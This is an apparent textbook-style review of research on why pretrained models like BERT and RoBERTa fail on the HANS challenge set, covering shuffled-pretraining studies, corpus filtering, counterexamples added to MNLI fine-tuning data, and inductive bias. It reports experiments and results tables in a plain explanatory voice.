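If BERT-like models do well on MNLI because pretraining taught them grammar, pretraining on ungrammatical text should hurt them badly. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, using RoBERTa's architecture and the 16 GB of books and Wikipedia that BERT was trained on. They shuffled the words within each sentence so that none stayed in its original position, pretrained the model on the shuffled text, then fine-tuned it on normal text. In milder versions, they kept runs of two, three or four words together. They also built a corpus by drawing words at random according to their frequency, which removes information about which words occur in the same sentence.

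The agreement column in the table gives results for the pretrained models alone, on Wikipedia sentences with a misleading noun before the verb. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pretraining text | MNLI | PAWS | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled, with runs of four words kept | 83.8% | 94.3% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6% | 89.7% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 71.9% | 58.6% | 65.4% |
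| No pretraining | 65.7% | 56.6% | not reported |

After pretraining on shuffled text, the model handled agreement very poorly, but its MNLI score was only 3.5 points lower than after normal pretraining. Normal pretraining added 20.4 points to the MNLI score of an untrained network, and shuffled pretraining added 16.9, over four-fifths as much. A model can therefore get most of the improvement on ordinary MNLI pairs after seeing hardly any normal English sentences before fine-tuning. That improvement had been one reason to hope that pretraining would help with HANS.

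The PAWS result is stranger, because those pairs can't be solved without attending to word order. But fine-tuning used PAWS examples in normal order, so the models could have learned about order then. To check this, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences as well. Accuracy on PAWS dropped noticeably, while several models still scored above 80% on MNLI, where most labels don't depend on word order. Evidently, fine-tuning can teach a model to use word order if the labels depend on it.

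The same experiment adds to the doubts about probes. Sinha and colleagues trained probes to predict which other word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The probe scored 80.4% on the normal model, 69.3% on the fully shuffled one and 74.2% on the one pretrained on random words. That last model's pretraining included no real sentences, yet its score was only about six points below the normal model's.

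Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) argued in reply, in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, that the shuffled text still contained some information about word order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before RoBERTa's rare words were split into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also ended up next to each other again by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 2,000 examples to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 82% of the time with vectors from the normal model, 66% with vectors from the model trained on shuffled text, and 50% with vectors from a model that received no information about word positions.

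They also found tasks on which shuffled pretraining lowers performance more. One involves sentences like *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*, where the model has to work out that *he* is Sid. On this and several other tasks that depend on context, the shuffled model scored an average of 8.1 points lower than the normal one, and fine-tuning did not make up the difference. Pretraining on real sentences therefore teaches models something useful about word order, but MNLI's ordinary test pairs are not a good way to detect it.

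### Is it enough to know which words are alike?

Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked language modelling succeeds mainly by learning which words occur together. This fits the distributional hypothesis, the idea in linguistics that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. If *tasty* and *delicious* have similar neighbours, a pretrained model can treat them alike, so a few fine-tuning examples containing one word will also teach it about the other.

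Chiang and Yogatama (2023), in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*, tested how far this explanation goes by inventing a language. Each meaning in it had two interchangeable words, *a* and *b*, and two different random processes generated sequences of meanings. In one pretraining corpus, either word could express a meaning in any context, so synonyms had similar neighbours:

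*p*(neighbouring words | *a*) ≈ *p*(neighbouring words | *b*).

In the other corpus, the *a* words appeared only in sequences from one process and the *b* words only in sequences from the other, so neighbouring words gave no evidence that *a* and *b* meant the same. After pretraining a model on each corpus, the researchers fine-tuned both models to detect whether certain meanings appeared in a certain order. The fine-tuning examples used only *a* words and came from only one of the random processes.

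When the test switched to *b* words, only one of the two pretrained models could generalise, the one whose pretraining made synonyms look alike. This ability faded as the number of fine-tuning examples grew, unless a tenth of them used *b* words in sequences from the other process. When the test kept the *a* words but took its sequences of meanings from the other process, both pretrained models beat a model without pretraining, and knowing the synonyms gave no advantage. Something in pretraining other than knowledge of synonyms therefore helped with this second kind of shift, which Chiang and Yogatama compare to the misleading correlations that HANS exposes.

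They then tested the real BERT after fine-tuning it on MNLI and on film reviews. They replaced words, phrases or sentences in the test examples with paraphrases and measured how much the fine-tuned model's answer changed. They also measured how differently the pretrained model predicted the contexts of the original and the paraphrase. If fine-tuned models generalise because pretraining taught them which expressions are equivalent, the two measures should be strongly correlated, but the correlation was below 0.15 on both tasks. This experiment is less conclusive than the one with the invented language, since it covers only paraphrases and uses a single predicted word to assess each context.

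### Learning English tasks from German, code and proteins

Orhan's finding that pretraining on other languages or on code helps with English tasks comes from two benchmarks. In SCAN, a model translates simple English commands into action codes, so *turn left twice* becomes LTURN LTURN. In COGS, it translates more natural sentences into logical formulas. Both test models on new combinations of familiar parts, and an answer counts only if it is exactly right.

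Orhan compared versions of T5, a pretrained model that takes text as input and produces text as output, and a smaller model trained to translate German into French. The *jump* column covers the part of SCAN that tests whether a model can use *jump* where it has seen other verbs:

| Model | Pretraining | SCAN average | SCAN *jump* | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | None | 43.3% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
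| T5 | Mostly English web text | 65.2% | 93.6% | 83.3% |
| T5 | 101 languages, under 5% English | 56.1% | 9.7% | 83.4% |
| T5 | Mostly computer code | 66.4% | 5.2% | 82.6% |
| T5 | Protein sequences | 32.5% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| Translation model | None | 59.4% | 2.9% | 62.7% |
| Translation model | German to French | 70.6% | 62.7% | 83.4% |

On COGS, pretraining on code helped about as much as pretraining on English, although the code corpus also contained some natural language. The SCAN average doesn't show that T5 needed mostly English pretraining to handle *jump* well. Knowing English words apparently helps a model substitute one for another. But the German-to-French model also improved greatly on *jump* without training on any English text.

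It isn't clear what the successful kinds of pretraining have in common. Orhan notes that they all used large vocabularies, while proteins have a small one. Orhan also suggests that some of the benefit may have little to do with content. For example, pretraining might just leave the weights at a convenient scale. Chiang and Yogatama found some evidence against this explanation. When they shuffled the weights within each part of a pretrained model, which preserves the weights' overall statistics, the result was barely better than no pretraining.

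Exposure to English may still have inflated some COGS scores. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, note that COGS depends on controlling where a word has appeared. For instance, its training set might use *hedgehog* only as a subject, and its test set might use it as an object. But T5's pretraining text already contains *hedgehog* as an object, so that use isn't new to the model. When they replaced such words with invented strings or entirely new tokens, T5's accuracy fell. The drop was larger for the new tokens and grew with the amount of pretraining data. Exposure therefore helped partly by giving T5 examples that the test was supposed to withhold.

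### Removing a construction from the text

Deleting a structure from the pretraining text is the most direct way to test whether exposure to it matters. Warstadt describes such an experiment on English question formation in *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*. *The man who has gone has seen the cat* becomes *Has the man who has gone seen the cat?* A learner who has met only simple sentences might conclude that the first *has* moves to the front, which would give *Has the man who gone has seen the cat?* The correct rule moves the *has* in the main clause.

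Earlier studies found that pretrained models fine-tuned on ambiguous examples usually adopt the correct rule, while models without pretraining usually adopt the crude one. But pretraining text contains some questions that distinguish the two rules, so the pretrained models might have learned the correct rule from those. Warstadt and his collaborators therefore pretrained 48 RoBERTa models from scratch, half of them on text filtered to remove such questions. The corpora covered both written and spoken English and ranged from one million to one billion words. The researchers then tested, on eight types of sentence, whether each model gave the correct question a higher probability than the incorrect one.

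The filter removed 1.7% of the billion-word corpus, including 99% of the decisive examples, though only 51% of what it removed was decisive. Removing this text made the models slightly worse at forming questions, and only for written English. It did not affect their judgements about other points of grammar. The best models learned the correct rule indirectly, from other sentences that show how English clauses are built.

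Warstadt is cautious about this success because it occurred only in the best case and may not be easy to reproduce. The few decisive examples that the filter missed might also have affected the result. Based on the filter's error rates, they would make up roughly one part in 11,000 of the original corpus.

Later studies extended the method. *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil et al., 2024) removed a wide range of constructions from training text, one group at a time. Both LSTMs and transformers (the type of network BERT is) still did surprisingly well on the missing constructions. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studied odd phrases like *a beautiful five days*. Models learned to accept these phrases without seeing any examples, but did worse when the researchers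 also removed related phrases such as *a few days*.

These results make the first step of the exposure argument less important than it seemed. A model can sometimes learn a structure that its pretraining text lacks, so it may still learn a rare one. Missing exposure is even less likely to explain most failures on HANS, because the constructions it tests are common, although BERT's trouble with passives may have a different cause from its other failures.

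### Can a model learn entailment from text?

A model may represent the structure of two sentences without having learned whether one follows from the other. BERT's handling of negation is an example. Ettinger gave BERT statements like *A robin is a ___* and compared the probabilities of *bird* and *tree*. Both sizes of BERT gave the true completion the higher probability every time. For negated statements like *A robin is not a ___*, both gave the false completion, *bird*, the higher probability every time.

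Ettinger's explanation is that language models learn whatever cues best predict words, and negation often predicts very little. Almost anything could follow *A robin is not a*, for example. BERT did much better on negative sentences that people might actually say, such as *Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___*. On a small set of these, the larger BERT always gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one. She suspects that such statements are more frequent in the training data. Word prediction therefore rewards a model for handling negation in familiar statements, but perhaps not for learning what *not* means in general.

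There is a theoretical argument that text contains more information about entailment than this suggests. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, assume that writers are truthful and avoid wasting words. Suppose someone has written *The doctor near the actor danced*. Adding *The doctor danced* would tell the reader nothing new, so it would be as pointless as writing *The doctor danced* twice. In general, if sentence *x* entails sentence *y*, then

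*p*(*x*, then *y*) / *p*(*x*, then stop) = *p*(*y*, then *y*) / *p*(*y*, then stop).

If *x* does not entail *y*, then *y* adds information after *x*, and the left side is larger. Merrill and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, anyone with a perfect model of such text could use its probabilities to determine which sentences entail which.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to actual language models and several entailment datasets. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory. Models tended to give entailed sentences relatively higher probabilities as continuations. The researchers suggest that this is because people often restate things when they explain them.

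So real text carries a signal about entailment, and language models learn some of it, but only as small differences in how likely one sentence is to follow another. Fine-tuning still has to connect that signal to MNLI's labels.

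## What happens when counterexamples are added to the fine-tuning data or removed from it?

If BERT fails on HANS because few MNLI examples require it to use grammar, a small change to the fine-tuning data should change its behaviour a lot. Researchers have tested this by adding examples that contradict the overlap heuristic and by removing the few that MNLI already contains.

### Counterexamples in MNLI

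McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's training set for pairs to which each heuristic applies and counted how often it gives the right label:

| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The heuristics are nested, so the counts in the first row include those in the other two. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words is right on 89% of these pairs. Its 261 errors make up less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs.

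Such a small share gives fine-tuning very little to work with, because fine-tuning lowers the average loss over all the pairs. The loss on one pair is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a model can't tell the two kinds of overlap pair apart, and gives entailment a probability of 0.892 on all 2,419 of them. If we treat neutral and contradiction as one label, its average loss on these pairs is

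−(0.892 ln 0.892 + 0.108 ln 0.108) ≈ 0.34.

Learning the correct rule for overlap pairs would lower the average loss over the whole training set by only 0.34 × 2,419 / 392,702 ≈ 0.002. For comparison, guessing evenly among the three labels gives an average loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The 261 counterexamples are also weaker evidence against the overlap heuristic than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in *I don't care* and *I care*. A model can get these right by learning that a negation found only in the premise signals contradiction, and still use the overlap heuristic everywhere else. The other 128 include pairs in which word order matters, such as *A subcategory of accuracy is consistency* and *Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency*.

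Min and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are rare because crowdworkers who had to write an entailed sentence reused the premise's words to save effort. McCoy and colleagues expect any NLI dataset made this way to have the same problem, since MNLI has it despite covering many genres.

Other counts differ. Tu and colleagues found 727 pairs in MNLI with complete overlap and no entailment. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) reports 241, of which 69 are neutral and 172 are contradictions. All three teams describe overlap in almost the same words, so the counts probably differ because of details such as how each program treats capital letters, punctuation and repeated words. Even the largest count is under 0.2% of the training set.

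The heuristic seems to affect predictions only when overlap is complete. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI's image-caption pairs. When the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, BERT got 99.7% of the entailed pairs right but only 13.3% of the non-entailed pairs. In one non-entailed pair, the premise is *The young lady is giving the old man a hug* and the hypothesis is *The young man is giving the old man a hug*. When the premise contained at least 80% of the words but not all of them, the figures were 92.9% and 83.0%. These captions are much more natural than HANS's template sentences, so this is further evidence that strange wording doesn't cause the failures.

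Rajaee and colleagues also tested for the bias before fine-tuning by turning NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task that the pretrained model could attempt directly. The model showed no preference for either label. Fine-tuning on a few examples was enough to create a bias towards entailment, and balancing those examples by overlap partly prevented it.

### Teaching BERT with swapped subjects and objects

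According to the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT already represents grammar but has not learned that NLI requires it. If so, adding a few counterexamples with one construction to the fine-tuning data should be enough to improve BERT on that construction and on others. The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis says that BERT lacks the grammatical information and has to learn each construction separately. That should take many more examples, and training on one construction should do little for the rest.

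To test these predictions, Min and colleagues took simple sentences from MNLI and swapped their subjects and objects. In the most successful version, they replaced the original premise with the original hypothesis and used the swapped sentence as the new hypothesis. This gave pairs like *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* and *16 El Grecos contain this small collection*, which they labelled as non-entailment. Some sentences were odd (*A lot of noise made the carriage*), and some labels were wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller very likely met the buyer.

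They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI plus 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs, with 15 runs for each size, and compared the results with 100 runs on MNLI alone. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, average accuracy rose from 28% to 46% with 101 extra pairs, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. Most of the improvement therefore needed only 405 extra pairs, about 0.1% of the training set.

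The next table breaks down the lexical overlap results. Pairs are "valid" if the premise entails the hypothesis and "invalid" otherwise. The columns marked "added" give accuracy after training with 1,215 extra pairs.

| Construction in HANS | Invalid, MNLI only | Invalid, added | Valid, MNLI only | Valid, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% | none in HANS | none in HANS |
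| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Conjunctions | 45% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Passives | 1% | 13% | 100% | 67% |

Training on swaps clearly helped with constructions that the added pairs weren't built to teach, as the Missed Connection Hypothesis predicts. With relative clauses, for instance, BERT became much better at recognising that *The actors called the banker who the tourists saw* does not entail *The banker called the tourists*.

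The improvement was much smaller for the other two heuristics. Accuracy on invalid pairs rose from 5% to 23% for the subsequence heuristic and from 13% to 18% for the constituent heuristic. BERT also remained very poor at invalid passives. Min and colleagues conclude that the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may be true of passives, and that BERT might need many more examples to learn how the passive affects entailment.

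The researchers also tried several other kinds of added data. Pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels had no reliable effect, and scores on invalid overlap pairs ranged from 19% to 35% depending on how many they added. Rewriting sentences in the passive helped far less than swapping, and did not improve accuracy on HANS's own passive sentences, which was 1%.

Swapping the hypothesis while keeping MNLI's original premise was also less effective, reaching 44%. Those premises often contain different words, as in *There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection*, so many of the pairs probably didn't have complete overlap and therefore weren't counterexamples to the heuristic.

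Accuracy rose on invalid pairs but fell on valid ones, and overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%. A mixture of 405 swapped and passive pairs raised overall accuracy to 65% and kept accuracy on valid overlap pairs at 92%. This may be because some of the passive pairs were entailments, which would discourage the model from rejecting overlap pairs in general.

### Training on HANS-like examples

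McCoy and colleagues added many more examples to MNLI. They generated 30,000 new pairs from HANS's own templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

This result is little evidence about the effect of pretraining, because ESIM, the older network without BERT's pretraining, also scored between 99% and 100% on every part. With a thousand examples of each template, a model can learn which label goes with each template. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five further experiments. In each, they withheld six of the 30 kinds of HANS pair from training, then tested the model on those six.

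Some of these experiments withheld both the valid and the invalid pairs for a construction, which makes it possible to see whether a model can tell them apart without having trained on either:

| Withheld construction | BERT, invalid | BERT, valid | ESIM, invalid | ESIM, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, lexical overlap | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Relative clauses, lexical overlap | 84% | 100% | 4% | 97% |
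| Adverbs (*probably* or *certainly*) | 84% | 96% | 33% | 100% |
| Clauses after verbs (*said that* or *remembered that*) | 98% | 43% | 0% | 94% |
| Clauses after *unless* or *because* | 100% | 3% | 51% | 6% |

The rows for relative clauses and adverbs are the best evidence here that pretraining helped. BERT did well on both kinds of pair, while ESIM, trained with the same added examples, predicted "entailment" for most of them whether or not that was correct. BERT must have learned something about *probably* and *certainly* in pretraining that wasn't in the added examples. The difference in architecture may also have contributed.

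In the last row, by contrast, BERT answered "non-entailment" to nearly every pair with a withheld *unless* or *because* clause, even valid ones such as the inference from *Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors* to *The banker ran*. The extra data made BERT worse at these valid pairs, since it had got almost all of them right after training on MNLI alone.

Passives gave the most extreme results. BERT scored 0% on valid passives when the only passives in its training data were invalid, and 0% on invalid passives when the only ones were valid. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the first case BERT learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. The second result fits the opposite rule, that every passive premise is a sign of entailment.

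They also tested BERT on comparative sentences from another challenge set, such as *the cat is not more nasty than the dog*, some of them lengthened with extra adjectives and phrases. Training on HANS-like pairs raised accuracy on the short invalid pairs from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%. HANS's sentences are mostly short, so BERT may have applied what it learned mainly to short sentences.

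### A better rule, or another crude one?

Given these results, BERT may only have replaced the overlap heuristic with another crude rule that happens to do better on HANS. That would undermine Min and colleagues' conclusion that the swapped sentences led BERT to use abstract grammatical knowledge.

One candidate rule is to answer "non-entailment" if the noun before the verb in the hypothesis came after that verb in the premise. This rule correctly rejects the swapped sentences. It also rejects the invalid pairs with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, because they all move a noun from after the verb to before it. For example, the rule rejects the premise *The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists* paired with the hypothesis *The presidents saw the tourists*, because *presidents* comes after *saw* in the premise and before it in the hypothesis.

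The rule also accounts for what happened with passives. *The tourists supported the authors* follows from *The authors were supported by the tourists*, but the rule wrongly rejects the inference because *tourists* has moved to the other side of the verb. It wrongly accepts the inference from *The senators were helped by the managers* to *The senators helped the managers* because *senators* stays in front of the verb. In the experiment with 1,215 swapped pairs, BERT answered "entailment" for 67% of the valid passives and 87% of the invalid ones. It's hard to explain why BERT accepted the invalid ones more often if it had learned to work out who did what to whom.

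The rule doesn't explain why BERT also improved from 2% to 50% on pairs like *The managers heard the secretary resigned* and *The managers heard the secretary*, where no noun changes sides. To apply the rule, BERT would need to identify nouns and verbs in new sentences, so it would still use some grammatical information from pretraining. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the Missed Connection Hypothesis, in which BERT had usable information about sentence structure that fine-tuning on MNLI alone didn't lead it to use. It doesn't show that BERT began to use a full analysis of the sentences.

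In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained a small LSTM to classify artificial sequences of ten numbers. The correct label depended on a "strong" feature, such as whether the same number appeared twice in a row. In the initial 200,000 training sequences, the strong feature always occurred with a "weak" feature that was easier to detect, the presence of the number 2. They then added varying numbers of sequences that contained only one of the two features.

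Adding sequences with only the weak feature (the number 2), which are like invalid HANS pairs that have overlap without entailment, taught the model not to rely on that feature. But across all the experiments, it had no significant effect on accuracy for sequences with only the strong feature, which correspond to entailed pairs without overlap. When counterexamples made up 1% of the training data or less, the model tended to move from one crude rule to another. When the strong feature was the hardest one to detect, the model often failed to adopt the correct rule even when sequences with only the weak feature were as common as sequences with both.

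Jha and colleagues acknowledge that these findings may not carry over to BERT, because their network was small and had no pretraining. MNLI is also more favourable than their starting data. Zhang and Pavlick found that over 98% of MNLI's entailed pairs lack complete overlap, so a model already sees plenty of entailment without the weak feature. In the artificial task, counterexamples worked best when the training data contained many such sequences.

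Jha and colleagues rightly warn that testing only the targeted heuristic can exaggerate the benefit of counterexamples. Rajaee and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT, which is biased against predicting entailment when the premise and hypothesis share few words. When the premise contained some of the hypothesis's words but under 20% of them, BERT classified only 55.5% of entailed pairs correctly, compared with 96.7% of non-entailed pairs. Three methods that improved its results on HANS, one of which changes the loss instead of the data, barely reduced this bias.

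### How pretraining affects learning from rare examples

Tu and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by asking why some pretrained models do better on HANS than others when all of them train on the same data. They fine-tuned five models on MNLI and on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), the paraphrase dataset, and tested them on HANS and the Quora part of PAWS:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
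|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| Smaller BERT | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| Larger BERT | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

The model without pretraining did no better on HANS than the 50% it would have scored by always answering "entailment". Pretraining, a larger model and more pretraining text all improved the score. But they made little difference on PAWS, where all five models scored far below the roughly 69% they would have got by always answering "not a paraphrase".

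Tu and colleagues suggested that pretrained models make gains on HANS because they are better at learning from the rare counterexamples in MNLI. They tested this by ranking MNLI's non-entailed pairs by overlap and removing more and more of them, starting with those that had the most. HANS accuracy fell steadily for every pretrained model. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pretrained models did about as badly as models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

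They conclude, largely from this experiment, that pretraining doesn't enable extrapolation to unseen patterns, but helps a model generalise from patterns that are present in the fine-tuning data but rare. The result directly challenges the exposure argument, because these models had the same pretraining as before, including the same passives and relative clauses, and still lost their advantage when a small part of the fine-tuning data was removed.

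The experiment provides only limited evidence about extrapolation. It removed 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. This also made the heuristic more reliable, because nearly all the remaining pairs with high overlap are entailments. The training data therefore supports the heuristic that the model follows. The result shows that pretraining doesn't override strong evidence for a crude rule, but it doesn't show what the model would do if the data didn't settle whether the rule holds.

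A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence that removing counterexamples affects how a model generalises. While training BERT on several datasets at once, Tu and colleagues removed 228 of the 364,000 pairs in Quora Question Pairs. All 228 were non-paraphrases whose two sentences contained exactly the same words. Accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random pairs reduced it only to 44.3%.

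Rajaee and colleagues found what seems to be contrary evidence. They took a BERT model that had already been fine-tuned and trained it further on examples that a very simple model never learns, or learns once and then forgets. This raised accuracy on invalid HANS pairs from 29% to 56%. Removing the counterexamples from the selected set of 66,000 pairs hardly affected the result, although many people had assumed that the method worked because counterexamples made up a relatively large share of the set.

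The two findings are compatible, because BERT had already trained on all of MNLI, including the counterexamples, before the extra training began. The simple model also easily learns pairs that fit the heuristic, so the selected set probably contained few of them. Extra training without those pairs may weaken the heuristic even if it includes no counterexamples. The balance between supporting and contradicting examples may matter as well as the number of counterexamples.

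Min and colleagues' results also limit what "unseen patterns" can mean. Their added pairs all had swapped subjects and objects, yet BERT improved on invalid pairs with relative clauses and conjunctions. Pretrained models can therefore generalise from one construction to others. However, Tu and colleagues did not find a model that rejected the overlap heuristic when the fine-tuning data contained hardly any counterexamples to it.

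### How many examples does a model need?

Pretrained models need much more data to learn PAWS than HANS. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on up to 11,990 pairs from each. Every model soon reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly and only approached 90% with the full set. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex structures. HANS pairs also come from a small number of templates, which makes them easier to learn.

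This may explain why pretraining helped on HANS and not on PAWS. Quora Question Pairs contains only 247 non-paraphrases with identical words, which is probably too few for a model to learn such a difficult pattern. Results within HANS show a similar effect. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI contradict the lexical overlap heuristic but not the narrower subsequence or constituent heuristics. BERT scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, compared with 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

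Rare examples might also need more passes over the data. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 passes instead of the usual three or four. MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three, while HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth. The training loss on non-entailed pairs with high overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Stopping when MNLI accuracy levelled off would miss the later improvement on HANS.

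The benefit of longer training looks smaller in later work. Rajaee and colleagues compared three passes through the training data with 20 and found that BERT's accuracy on invalid HANS pairs rose only from 29.3% to 32.6%, while RoBERTa's stayed at 48.2%. Their BERT averaged 63.9% on HANS after three passes, slightly more than Tu and colleagues reported after longer training. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from other differences between the experiments.

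Training on related tasks at the same time can also help a model learn more from rare examples. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI together with SNLI, Quora Question Pairs and PAWS, using a separate output layer for each dataset. HANS accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.2%. Leaving out PAWS lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and leaving out the Quora pairs lowered it by 5.0, so even ordinary paraphrase data helped. RoBERTa's HANS accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because the model already learned well from MNLI's counterexamples.

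The same approach of adding data from related tasks raised accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% for BERT and from 42.6% to 51.7% for RoBERTa. Most of BERT's gain depended on the 228 non-paraphrases in the main dataset. Removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, which served as extra data, made little more difference than removing random pairs. The related tasks therefore seem to have helped mainly by letting the model learn more from the few relevant examples in its main task.

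### Changing the data for later models

Zhang and Pavlick ran a related experiment on Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned it on MNLI, then trained it further on data in which every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy on HANS pairs with overlap but no entailment fell towards zero. Even a model some sixty times the size of the smaller BERT could lose its ability to handle these pairs when the fine-tuning data consistently favoured the heuristic.

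The main question was whether ordinary machine-written training data would have the same effect. Another copy of Llama 2 wrote 1.8 million NLI pairs. Complete overlap was more than twice as common in these pairs as in MNLI, and about 92% of the overlapping pairs were entailments, compared with 90% in MNLI. Further training on this data didn't consistently make the model worse on HANS, although training on more of the original MNLI data gave better results in most settings. This is roughly what one would expect if the balance of examples matters, since it had hardly changed.

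Language models can also generate counterexamples. The survey *Data Augmentation using Large Language Models* (2024) describes DISCO, a method that finds parts of an NLI pair where an edit could change the label and prompts GPT-3 to make the edits. Another method, TDG, finds groups of examples that are difficult for models and generates more of them. Such methods reduce the need for hand-written templates, but researchers still have to check whether a model trained on the generated examples has learned the intended rule.

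Changing the fine-tuning data can correct biases that come from pretraining. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) tested this on image tasks such as recognising blond hair, which is correlated with being a woman in a dataset of celebrity faces. When the researchers weakened that correlation in the fine-tuning data, the model became much less biased and kept most of the accuracy it had gained from pretraining.

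It's harder to add counterexamples when nobody knows which unwanted correlation the data contains. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (O'Riordan, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, whose answers on unrelated topics also shifted politically. The paper proposes a way to find such correlations from the weights of a fine-tuned model, without labelled counterexamples.

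O'Riordan argues for removing the misleading correlation rather than the feature itself, because the model may need the feature for the task. Word overlap, for example, is evidence of entailment in most pairs. When Min and colleagues trained BERT to rely less on it, BERT rejected a third of HANS's valid passives, nearly all of which it had previously accepted.

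## Why would a pretrained model prefer a surface rule to a grammatical one?

Fine-tuning data can fit a surface rule and a grammatical rule equally well. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to pretrain models on small amounts of text, gives an example. Suppose *The big dog barked* has the label 1 and *A dog barked* has the label 0. The label could depend on whether the sentence contains an adjective or on whether it contains *the*. If adjectives and *the* always occur together in the training data, we can only find out which rule a model has learned by testing it on sentences that contain just one of the two, such as *A big dog barked* and *The dog barked*.

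When the fine-tuning data fit both a surface rule and a grammatical one, which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias. This bias comes partly from the network's architecture and the way training adjusts its weights. It also comes partly from pretraining, which sets the weights from which fine-tuning starts and so affects which rules are easy to learn. MNLI contains some counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, but so few that inductive bias should still matter a great deal.

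### Testing preference separately from knowledge

A model that uses a surface rule may not know the grammatical alternative, or it may know it and still not use it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built a dataset to separate these possibilities. Its name is the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), and it uses nine yes-or-no features of sentences:

| Type | Feature |
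|---|---|
| Surface | Is the first word *the*? |
| Surface | Is the sentence longer than a certain number of words? |
| Surface | Does it contain *the*? |
| Surface | Does *the* come before *a*? |
| Surface | Is It Written in Title Case? |
| Linguistic | Does it have an irregular past-tense verb, such as *slept*? |
| Linguistic | Does it have an adjective? |
| Linguistic | Is it like *Sue is eager to sleep* rather than *Sue is likely to sleep*? |
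| Linguistic | Is the main verb in the *-ing* form? |

The two sentences about Sue look alike, but only the first attributes a property (eagerness) to her. The last feature also requires grammatical analysis. *Cats who eat mice are purring* and *Cats who are eating mice purr* both contain a verb ending in *-ing*, but only the first has the feature.

Each feature has a control task, in which the label depends on that feature alone. If a model does well on the control, it can represent the feature well enough to use it. Warstadt and colleagues then paired every linguistic feature with every surface feature, which gave 20 ambiguous tasks. These sentences come from the task that pairs the *-ing* form with the word *the*:

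| Use | Sentence | Main verb in *-ing* form | Contains *the* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Inoculation | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | Yes | No | 1 |
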